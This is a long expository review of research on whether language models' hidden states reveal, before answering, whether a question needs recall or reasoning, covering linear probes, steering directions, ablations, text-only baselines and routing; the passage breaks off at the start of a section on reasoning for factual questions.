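# Can Language Models Tell Before Answering Whether a Question Needs Recall or Reasoning?

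## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is tested

A large language model is a program that answers questions by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws some answers from parametric knowledge, the facts stored during training in its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model). It can work out others from the question. Developers can also have the model fetch outside documents before it answers (search) or write out intermediate steps before its final answer (written reasoning). A system can decline to give a definite answer (abstention) or pass the question to a person. All of these options take time or money and suit some questions better than others, so it would be useful to predict, before the model answers, which treatment a question needs. Sending questions to different treatments based on such predictions is called routing.

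Someone could ask a language model three questions: what the capital of the USA is, what year the American wrestler Yokozuna was born, and how many clips Natalia sold in April and May if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The third question comes from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics exercises.

The questions about the capital and the birth year are recall questions, because their answers depend on stored facts that can't be derived from the wording. The question about Natalia's clips is a reasoning question, because its answer follows from what it states plus general rules. Anyone who can halve 48 and add the result to 48 can get 72. Many questions are mixed. For example, working out how old Albert Einstein turned in 1900 requires remembering that he was born in 1879 and then subtracting. Programming tasks are another common example, and *The Reasoning-Memorization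 Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats them as requiring both abilities.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) offer a useful test for recall. One exam item asks what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a reader who has never seen the term usually cannot derive it from the prompt. For reasoning, they require a chain of intermediate steps in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the steps so far.

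Their definitions describe how a model reaches an answer, though, and a model can reach the same answer in different ways. A model that has seen three exercises like Natalia's may have to work through the fourth. After ten thousand, it may complete the next one from a learned pattern, and if the exercise itself was in its training data, it may repeat the answer. The question about Natalia's clips is a reasoning question in all three cases, because the answer follows from the text.

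### Three predictions

A type prediction is a forecast of whether a question calls for recall or reasoning. A success prediction is a forecast of whether the model's answer will be correct. A system that has to decide what to do next needs a third kind of prediction, a forecast of what help would improve the answer.

A model can answer some questions of a given type correctly and others incorrectly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, for the birth years of well-known people. It correctly gave 1809 for Charles Darwin and 1879 for Einstein, but gave 1972 for the wrestler Yokozuna, who was born in 1966. All three are recall questions, so even a perfect prediction of question type would not have shown that the model would get Yokozuna's birth year wrong.

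Two questions can also be equally hard for a model but need different kinds of help. Suppose a model gets Yokozuna's birth year right one time in ten, and the product of two eight-digit numbers just as rarely. A success prediction would rate the two questions alike. Search would probably settle the birth year but do little for the multiplication, which needs a calculator or some written working.

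A question's type, as defined here, is the same whoever answers it, but success and the need for help vary from model to model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) argues that whether a task needs a tool depends on what the particular model can do without it, so a single fixed label per question is misleading. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, raise a related objection to SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Its compilers marked "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable, and that label stays the same however much the answerer knows about mountains. A model could sort such questions perfectly by reading comprehension alone, without any information about itself.

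Predicting whether help will improve an answer is harder than predicting whether the answer will be right, because it requires comparing the answer with the help and the answer without it. A model that is already right gains nothing from a search, and a model that is wrong may stay wrong after one. A low predicted chance of success therefore suggests that the model will answer incorrectly, but doesn't show whether a search would help.

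### What counts as before answering

A model reads the whole question before it produces any output. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take their measurement after the last token of the question and before the first token of output. A forecast made at that point comes before answering in the sense that it can use only the question and whatever the model has computed while reading it.

Many familiar measures of confidence are taken after the model has started generating text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, uses two of them for comparison. One lets the model generate up to 20 tokens and averages its uncertainty over them. The other draws three extra answers and counts how many agree with the original. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads the model's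 internal state 48 tokens into the written reasoning and, in its main check, leaves out cases where the model has already stated an answer. Even so, across questions the internal state did not beat every method that read only the visible text.

Signals like these may well be more accurate, since the model has had longer to compute and has already written text that can serve as evidence, but they indicate whether an answer already under way is going well. Seo and colleagues separate prediction, which happens before the answer exists, from detection, which examines the finished answer. They warn that detection can become a test of reading comprehension on the question and answer. A system that compares three sampled answers must also generate all three first, which defeats the purpose if the aim was to decide whether a direct answer was worth attempting.

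Stated confidence is a borderline case. Researchers can ask a model, in a separate prompt before it attempts the question, to estimate the percentage chance that it will answer correctly. The model then writes a number but no part of the answer.

### How researchers label a question

Testing a prediction requires a true value to compare it with. For success, this is fairly easy to get by running the model and grading its answer, although a model that samples its words at random may be right on one run and wrong on the next. The true values for type and help are harder to establish, and researchers have used four methods that do not measure quite the same thing.

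The easiest method is to label a question by the dataset it comes from. Hong and colleagues count GSM8K and its multilingual version as reasoning. They count PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam collection as recall. But most datasets mix the two types. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in 11 biomedical test sets, several of which other researchers use to measure medical reasoning, and found that only 32.8% relied heavily on reasoning. Datasets also differ in length, vocabulary and format, so a classifier can appear to recognise the question type when it has only learned to recognise the dataset. A model may also answer a factual question by inference, so Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, uses "factual recall" as the name of a task category and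 makes no claim about how the model finds the answer.

A judge can instead rate questions one by one. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score questions from a broad exam called MMLU-Pro on a scale from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). They classed questions scoring above 0.5 as reasoning and those at 0.5 or below as memory. The judge prompt in *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical test set, allows only the labels "Understanding" and "Reasoning", with no option for a question that needs both.

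Human experts also have difficulty separating recall questions from reasoning questions. Thapa and colleagues took a dataset of medical questions that experts had labeled as knowledge or reasoning, and asked another medical expert to label 100 of them afresh. The two sets of labels matched 79% of the time, so a forecast that agrees with such labels in four cases out of five may be as good as the labels allow. The categories are also loose. One of their reasoning-heavy examples describes a mechanic with wheezing and contracted pupils and asks for the best treatment. Answering it requires inference from the symptoms and recall of a drug's name, so the question is mixed by the stricter definition.

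Sometimes it is unclear whether the label or the model is wrong. Hong and colleagues discuss a question about how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. The answer is "at the same speed". The judge labeled this a memory question, but the model's internal state fell on the reasoning side, and they count this as the model's mistake. Yet a student could answer correctly either by remembering the fact or by reasoning that speed depends on the air.

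#### Changing the numbers or the names

Another approach is to change the surface of a question and see how the model responds. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) alters exactly one number in a word problem that the model has solved. A model that has memorised the exercise may still give the old answer, while one that works it out should give the new one. Similarly, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by writing 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found lower accuracy on the variants, and took this as a sign of weak reasoning.

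A fall in accuracy can have causes other than memorisation. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of those models with a statistical test that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers allowed for this, the effect disappeared in half of the 8. Harder arithmetic therefore explained at least part of the apparent memorisation in those models.

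Controls can separate the two explanations. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated fresh versions of problems from several mathematics tests and gave them to 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25% on the 2024 AIME, a hard and widely copied American competition. Accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, which is widely copied but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less well known. If rewriting itself had made problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on Beyond-AIME too, so familiarity with the published problems is the better explanation.

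Changing names can affect a model's performance, as changing numbers can. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the familiar people and places in a document with invented ones, then asks questions that the document answers. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer. When the answer stayed the same, only three did significantly worse, and results across the models ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5.

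All these tests reveal something about how the model reaches an answer, averaged over many questions. An AIME problem is still a reasoning question even if a model has memorised it. The method also doesn't carry over to recall questions, because changing the name in a birth-year question changes the fact needed to answer it.

#### Measuring whether help helps

The most direct way to label whether help such as search improves a model's answer is to run the model on the question twice, once with the help and once without. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for search and sorts each question into one of four outcomes: search turned a wrong answer right, search turned a right answer wrong, both answers were right, or both were wrong. Researchers can do the same with written reasoning.

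Such a label depends on the question, the model and the search tool together. *R³AG* (2026) describes trivia questions that the model could answer alone but got wrong after reading misleading documents, and others where a good search tool found the evidence and a weaker one returned noise. A "both wrong" label might mean that no document would have helped, or only that this tool missed the right one. *EviCast* (2026) also notes that measuring the gain from search by comparing runs with and without it gives unstable estimates on small samples, and that each additional search tool requires more runs.

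We can't tell whether a question needs recall or reasoning by measuring whether search or written reasoning improves the answer, because written reasoning sometimes improves answers to plain factual questions too.

### Reading a forecast from hidden states

Much of the evidence about forecasts comes from inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Qwen3-4B, the model studied in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Researchers usually take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has read the whole prompt but has not started its answer.

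A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. The weights are learned from labelled examples, and the probe is tested on separate examples. Di Cicco fitted the probe on 80% of 444 programming tasks, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Di Cicco also chose the layer using only the fitting data, because choosing the layer that does best on the test data would inflate the result.

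There is a way of finding a direction that needs no fitting at all. Average the hidden states of the reasoning questions, average those of the recall questions, and subtract. This is the difference of means. To classify a new question, measure its position from the midpoint *m* between the two averages and see how far it lies along the difference *w*:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here *h* is the new hidden state, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with the recall average at (1, 0) and the reasoning average at (3, 2). The difference is (2, 2) and the midpoint is (2, 1). For a new question at (3, 1), subtracting the midpoint gives (1, 0). Multiplying the matching entries of (1, 0) and (2, 2) and adding gives 2, and dividing by the length of the difference, about 2.83, gives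 a score of roughly 0.71. Because the score is positive, the rule classifies the question as reasoning. A question at (1, 1) would score about −0.71 and be classified as recall.

The same arithmetic can predict things other than question type. Hong and colleagues average over reasoning questions and recall questions to predict type. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues apply the same formula to questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and so predict success. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) fits a probe to labels for whether a task needs a tool, which comes closer to predicting whether the tool would help. The labels determine what a probe predicts, so any flaws in them carry over to its predictions.

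The prediction comes from a probe that the researcher builds, and the model never receives the probe's output. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains enough information to make the prediction. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers, or could report it if asked.

### Scoring the forecast, and what to compare it with

The usual measure of such a forecast is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a success prediction gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions that the model then answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. Of the four possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

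AUROC depends only on the ranking, so researchers can report it without choosing a cutoff, but a working system has to choose one. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.75 but break any rule like "search if the score is below 0.5". A high AUROC shows that a good cutoff may exist, but not what it is.

A high AUROC also does not show what information the prediction is based on. The hidden state at the end of a question reflects the question's length, topic and format, along with any information the model has about its own abilities, and a probe can use any of these. Among the medical questions of Thapa and colleagues, those marked as reasoning tend to be much longer, and a classifier given only the word count is right 72% of the time. Nabi first compared two datasets whose questions differed in length, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.994. A probe should therefore be compared with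 a text-only baseline, a predictor that is given the question's length, words or embedding (a list of numbers that a separate model computes to summarise a text) but nothing from inside the model under test.

Di Cicco's study makes such a comparison for predicting success. The probe predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. Di Cicco then used a linear fit to subtract the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that prompt length predicted, and ran the probe again. It still reached 0.842. So length explains little of the result. Topic and wording could explain more, but the study did not test them.

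Seo and colleagues trained a baseline predictor on the output of a small sentence-embedding model, with 22.7 million parameters and presumably very little factual knowledge, to predict whether the much larger LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Such a predictor can learn, for example, that the larger model is weak on history or that yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by luck. They propose subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's and attributing the difference to information about the model itself. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the two kinds of information add up.

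Question type is largely a property of the text, so a classifier that reads only the text may predict it well. That would be useful for routing, because such a classifier takes little compute and doesn't run the model. But a strong text-only baseline weakens the claim that a probe has found the model's own assessment of the question. Predictors that rely on topic also tend to fail when the topics change. On ParaRel, a dataset of simple factual relations, the small model's forecasting score fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when Seo and colleagues tested it on subject areas absent from the training questions.

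## A direction in hidden states that separates recall questions from reasoning questions

Hong and colleagues give the most direct evidence that a model's hidden states reflect a question's type before the model answers. They computed the direction from the average hidden state for recall questions to the average for reasoning questions, and found that most questions fell on the side matching their labels. They also make the stronger claim that this direction controls whether the model reasons or relies on memory, so that shifting a hidden state along it switches the model from one mode to the other.

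The experiments covered four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests. Of the five sources of questions, only MMLU-Pro supplied both recall and reasoning questions, which were separated using GPT-4o's scores.

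In every layer, they took the difference between the mean hidden states of the two question types at the last token of the question. They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. This method doesn't use the labels, but the two types still formed two clusters. Chinese humanities questions landed near English trivia, and word problems in other languages landed near the English ones. So the difference between the two types is among the largest in these hidden states.

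The separation was clearest in the middle layers. The base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Mistral showed very similar patterns across layers, which suggests that the separation arises during pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

### Questions that fall in between

If the direction tracks how much reasoning a question needs, mixed questions should land in the middle. Hong and colleagues checked this by comparing each MMLU-Pro question's position along the direction with the score GPT-4o had given it. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.840 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for Mistral-7B. The researchers also plotted two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, as examples of mixed questions, and both lay near the boundary between the clusters.

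The correlations are high, but the scores partly measure how a question looks. GPT-4o's instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appeared word for word in a science textbook. The instructions also placed inference from humanities knowledge at the memory end of the scale. One worked example was a legal question about an injured neighbour. The instructions described it as requiring several steps of reasoning but gave it 0.35, which puts it among the memory questions. A hidden state that encoded only whether a question contained numbers, or whether it was about physics or law, would therefore correlate with these scores. Some agreement was also built in, because the direction came partly from MMLU-Pro questions sorted by the same scores.

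In the published version of the paper, Hong and colleagues add a check in which three people independently scored 100 questions. Their average scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.851. With the scores reduced to two classes, the three people's agreement with one another was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, the check shows that people and GPT-4o apply the scoring rules similarly, but not that the rules measure reasoning.

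The programming tasks' position near the boundary also has two possible explanations. The tasks may need both recall and reasoning, or they may be there only because they resemble neither trivia nor school mathematics. The direction was built from the contrast between those two groups, so it would not necessarily place a third kind of text at either end. Plotting some unrelated text, such as recipes, would help distinguish these explanations.

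### Pushing the hidden state along the direction

To test whether the direction affects answers, researchers can change the hidden state and see what the model does. Hong and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. One adds a multiple of the direction *r* to the hidden state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

A positive α pushes the hidden state towards the reasoning questions and a negative α pushes it towards the recall questions. The other removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction:

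*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. In the two-number example from the previous section, with a direction of (2, 2) and a hidden state of (3, 1), adding the direction with α = 0.1 gives (3.2, 1.2). Removing the direction subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to the direction and so has no component along it.

Removing the direction would be a good test of the bolder claim that it controls reasoning, because a model that needs the direction to reason should reason worse without it. Hong and colleagues define how to remove it but report no results from doing so, so all their evidence for control comes from adding the direction.

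They added the direction at one layer, to every token of the question, in the four base models. They used a positive α for the reasoning datasets and a negative α for the recall datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after adding the direction.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall part | PopQA | Chinese humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | Multilingual GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
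| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons and stayed the same in two, but the gains were very uneven. Nine were below two percentage points, and seven of the nine gains above five points were on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K, the clearest case of reasoning in the table, LLaMA3 gained 4.1 points and the other three models gained between 0.8 and 1.6. No model gained more than 2.2 points on PopQA, which is unsurprising, since a push cannot supply a fact that the model never stored.

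The large gains on MMLU-Pro might not come from better reasoning. The models had to answer within 200 tokens, and each question has up to ten options. A push that made a model finish its working sooner or state its choice more clearly would also raise the score.

Hong and colleagues also chose the sign of each push from the question's known label. They chose its size by trying values 0.05 apart on separate validation questions and keeping the best one. The table therefore shows only what a push can do when the question's type is already known. A working system would first have to predict the type, and a wrong prediction would push the model the wrong way.

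#### The 184 failed questions

Hong and colleagues also tested MMLU-Pro questions whose hidden states in LLaMA3-8B fell on the side that contradicted their GPT-4o scores. They kept only the 184 questions that the model had answered incorrectly, so accuracy started at 0. Moving each hidden state to the side that matched its score raised accuracy to 0.21, or about 39 correct answers.

One of their examples is a recall question about the data speed of a 4G network, which the model had placed among the reasoning questions. The model answered 10 gigabits per second before the push, and gave the accepted range of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second afterwards.

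The test included only questions that the model had got wrong, so accuracy started at 0 and could not fall. Any disturbance that altered the answers would have made some of them right by luck. With ten options, random guessing would get about a tenth of the questions right. A fair comparison would also count how many correct answers the same push made wrong.

#### Would any push do?

A simple control is to push the hidden state equally far in a random direction. Hong and colleagues report no such test. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran one for a related distinction in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They computed directions between deduction (applying a rule), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation) in the language model Qwen3-14B. They then steered the model on tasks it had previously failed.

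The chosen direction recovered 40.0% of the failed tasks, while 20 random directions of equal size recovered 31.7% on average. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. The test used at most 15 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and each task had only two or four options, which makes lucky recoveries common. The test also used a different model and examined a different distinction. Even so, it shows that random directions can recover many failed tasks. Without a comparison to random directions, we can't know how much of the rise to 0.21 is due to the particular direction used.

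Hong and colleagues got better evidence by varying the push over a range of positive and negative values and measuring accuracy on three datasets at each setting. Pushing towards reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, the set of rewritten GSM8K problems. Pushing towards memory lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic but raised it on the recall part of MMLU-Pro. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to raise accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another, then do the reverse when its sign changed, so the direction probably affects the answers.

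It is less certain what the direction represents, because it comes from contrasting mostly mathematical questions with mostly factual ones. Shifting hidden states along it might make the model treat its input as a mathematics exercise. That could improve its arithmetic and worsen its answers to trivia questions without switching it between general modes of reasoning and memory.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised parts of GSM8K, because pushing the hidden states towards memory harmed accuracy less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic. At α = −0.05, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly. But the direction comes from questions about stored facts, and recalling a fact may involve a different process from repeating a memorised solution to a reasoning question. The GSM-Symbolic problems also contain larger numbers, as Długosz and colleagues found, so disturbing the hidden states might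 harm accuracy more on these problems because their arithmetic is harder.

### Switching off parts of the model

Another way to look for separate processes is to disable parts of a model and see which questions it answers less accurately. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) did this with 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They ran the experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although their abstract also mentions the LLaMA-3 and Mistral families.

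The researchers recorded activity at the last token of each prompt in all 28 layers. They looked at attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and at neurons, the individual units that process the result. They classed 239 heads as specialised for recall, 219 as specialised for reasoning and 125 as mixed. About a third of the neurons responded differently to the two types of prompt.

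They then disabled the parts they had linked to each type of question. Without the recall parts, accuracy fell by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Without the reasoning parts, it fell by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions. Disabling an equally large random selection of parts lowered accuracy by 2% on both types.

The random selection makes this test better controlled than the pushes of Hong and colleagues, and the pattern is what we would expect if recall and reasoning depended on partly different components. But the experiment used only 30 questions of each type, so a drop of 15 percentage points amounts to four or five questions.

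It is also unclear which layers serve recall and which serve reasoning. Fartale and colleagues describe the early layers as serving recall and the late layers as serving reasoning. Yet when they divided the prompts into five groups, only layers 1, 2 and 18 specialised in reasoning across all five, while the layers that consistently specialised in recall ranged from 3 to 25.

The prompts themselves may explain much of the difference. One recall prompt uses six words to ask for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart uses 17 words to state that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and to ask which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts are puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the model has to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. Nearly three quarters of all attention heads distinguished the two sets, a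 difference so widespread that it may mostly reflect how different the texts are.

### How much the wording gives away

Nabi tested how far the text alone can explain the separation, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi first compared MATH-500, a collection of mathematics problems, with PopQA. To remove the difference in length, Nabi then tried pairing each reasoning question with a recall question of nearly the same length, but this left only 20 questions. The final version added GSM8K and the trivia collection TriviaQA. Nabi sorted the questions into ten-token length bands and selected 200 recall and 200 reasoning questions with similar lengths overall.

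Matching reduced the AUROC for length from 0.994 to 0.66. Nabi also trained a text-only baseline classifier on the word frequencies in each question, giving more weight to words that are rare across the dataset and ignoring word order.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 64.8% | 0.665 |
| Word frequencies | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| One direction in the hidden states | 99.8% | 1.000 |
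| All 1,024 numbers in the hidden state | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| Hidden states with shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.482 |

The word-frequency classifier misclassified about 16 of the 400 questions, and the hidden-state direction misclassified one. Nabi infers that the hidden states contain more information about question type than the words do. That may be true, but the words already separate these questions so well that the test can barely measure what the model adds.

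At the first layer, the direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992, practically the same as the word-frequency classifier. A model has done very little processing by the end of its first layer, so most of the separation is available before the model could have worked out much about how to answer.

Nabi's results support the narrow claim that one direction is enough to separate these questions, since using all 1,024 numbers gave no improvement. But the direction is not unique. Nabi compared the difference of means with the direction a fitted probe learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity averaged about 0.85 and fell to around 0.73 in the middle layers, even though both directions separated the questions almost perfectly there. Several directions can separate two groups that are this far apart.

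#### When the dataset gives away the type

Sahoo and colleagues took 250 tasks from each of three datasets, each containing a different kind of inference, and trained a probe that identified the kind with 100% accuracy. A probe trained to identify the dataset necessarily also reached 100%, because each kind came from only one dataset.

Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear fit could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks, but the test can't support so strong a conclusion. Each dataset had its own kind of inference, so subtracting the effect of the dataset also subtracted any effect of the kind of inference, and the probe would have failed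 whatever the model represented. They acknowledge that the subtraction may have removed a genuine signal, and leave a fairer test, which would subtract only the effects of the number of options and the response length, for later work.

Their experiment shows that a perfect probe score means little when each question type comes from its own dataset. This applies to all four of Nabi's datasets and to four of the five sources used by Hong and colleagues. The exception is MMLU-Pro, where recall and reasoning questions share a format, although subject matter and numbers still help tell them apart.

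Hong and colleagues argue that their direction cannot reflect superficial word patterns because it works across subjects, formats and languages. This rules out a direction based purely on English vocabulary. But German word problems contain digits and quantities just as English ones do, and questions containing numbers scored higher under the rules GPT-4o applied. Hong and colleagues report no text-only baseline to show how much of the separation such features explain.

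#### Questions with misleading wording

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that most probing studies omit a text-only baseline, and it counts a probe as evidence of information internal to the model only to the extent that the probe outperforms such a baseline. By that standard, Nabi's evidence is a difference of 0.009 in AUROC.

Probes on hidden states have more room to outperform text classifiers when the classification is harder. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that sorts tasks into six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. A word-frequency classifier reached 73%, sentence embeddings reached 62%, and probes on hidden states reached 90%. The probes extracted considerably more information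 than the simple text classifiers, although word frequencies alone were enough to classify most of the questions correctly.

A more direct test is to write questions whose wording suggests the wrong type. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar distinction this way in *Structured but Silent*. They separated queries that need only a fact, such as which element has the symbol Fe, from those that also need some processing, such as a comparison or adding up the stamps in several books. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between recall and reasoning, because the first category also includes facts that the model would have to look up.

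A probe on Llama 3.1 8B made this distinction with 97.3% accuracy on ordinary test queries. Choo and colleagues then had GPT-5 write queries with misleading cues and Claude Sonnet 5 check them. One query in the wider set gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests that answering requires checking current inventory, but the answer is already in the query.

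On the 70 misleading queries that targeted the distinction between facts and processing, the probe's accuracy fell to 67% (47 correct). Two text-only classifiers based on words and letter sequences got 44%, and a third based on sentence embeddings got 56% (39 correct).

So the hidden states contain something that these baselines miss, but the probe also depended heavily on the kind of wording that the test made misleading. Its advantage may only reflect better reading comprehension, since an 8-billion-parameter language model should capture the meaning of an awkward sentence better than a word counter or a small embedding model does. A good reader can tell that a question calls for arithmetic without knowing how they would answer it.

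Choo and colleagues also asked Llama to classify the ordinary queries in words, after showing it four examples. It got this distinction right 88.8% of the time, well below the probe's accuracy. However, the probe had learned from 1,600 labelled queries, which may partly explain the gap.

These results support the claim that a question's type can be read before the answer begins. They are much weaker evidence that the hidden state represents the process the model is about to use. To test that, researchers could vary the process while keeping the question the same. For example, they could train one copy of a model on an exercise until it had memorised the solution, and leave another copy to work the exercise out. The exercise should move towards the recall side in the first copy, measured against that copy's own direction, if the direction tracks the process, and stay where it was if the direction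 tracks how the question looks.

### Reusing a probe after the model changes

A probe that detects only the type of question may still be useful for routing, but the direction may move when operators update the model. Nabi tested whether it does by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that had been through reinforcement learning on GSM8K. In this kind of training, the model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. Whether the direction moves also matters for DiRL, a training method that computes a direction between reasoning and memorisation once and keeps it fixed throughout reinforcement learning.

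The two types of question remained just as easy to separate. A new probe fitted to the updated model had an AUROC of 1.000 and an accuracy of 99.5%. But the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. The direction changed little in the early layers, but around layer 15 the similarity fell to 0.17, which is close to a right angle. It partly recovered in later layers.

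Nabi also compared the hidden states that the two versions produced for the same question. Their cosine similarity was 0.99 in the first layer and 0.49 in the last, so the change extended well beyond the direction that separates recall from reasoning.

In the two-number example, the recall average was at (1, 0), the reasoning average was at (3, 2), and the probe's cutoff was halfway between them, at (2, 1). If an update moved the recall average to (1, 2) and the reasoning average to (4, 1), the new difference would be (3, −1), and its cosine similarity with the old difference of (2, 2) would be about 0.45.

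The two averages are now 3.16 apart, but only 1.41 apart along the old direction, so the old probe captures less than half of the separation. Its cutoff of 0 is also too low now. The average reasoning question still scores 1.41, but the average recall question now scores 0, up from −1.41. If recall questions are spread evenly around their average, the old probe would label about half of them as reasoning questions.

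Nabi did not test the old direction on the updated model, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. It could be small, because the old and new directions are still substantially related. Their cosine similarity is 0.45, while that of two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would be close to 0. Nabi also found two directions in the original model that differed noticeably but both worked almost perfectly. The study covers one very small model and one update, which someone else had trained, so it can't show how quickly the direction moves during training or whether larger models change as much.

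Hong and colleagues found similar patterns in base and instruction-tuned models, but this doesn't show that the direction is the same in both. Two versions of a model can separate the questions equally well along different directions.

Anyone who reuses a probe should therefore test it on labelled questions after every model update, checking how well it ranks them and whether its cutoff still works. Refitting takes little compute, since a difference of means needs one pass through the model for each question, and Nabi used only 400 questions. An operator who needs only the question's type could also use a word-frequency classifier, whose predictions don't change when the model does.

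## Factual questions that models answer better after reasoning

Writing out reasoning often improves a model's answers to questions about a single fact, such as whom someone married, even though the fact can't be derived. A system that sorts questions by type would naturally have the model write out its reasoning for reasoning questions and answer recall questions directly, but this policy wrongly assumes that reasoning doesn't help with recall.

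### Switching written reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied three models that can answer with or without written reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights, and therefore the same stored facts, in both settings, so any difference in accuracy must come from how it uses those facts.

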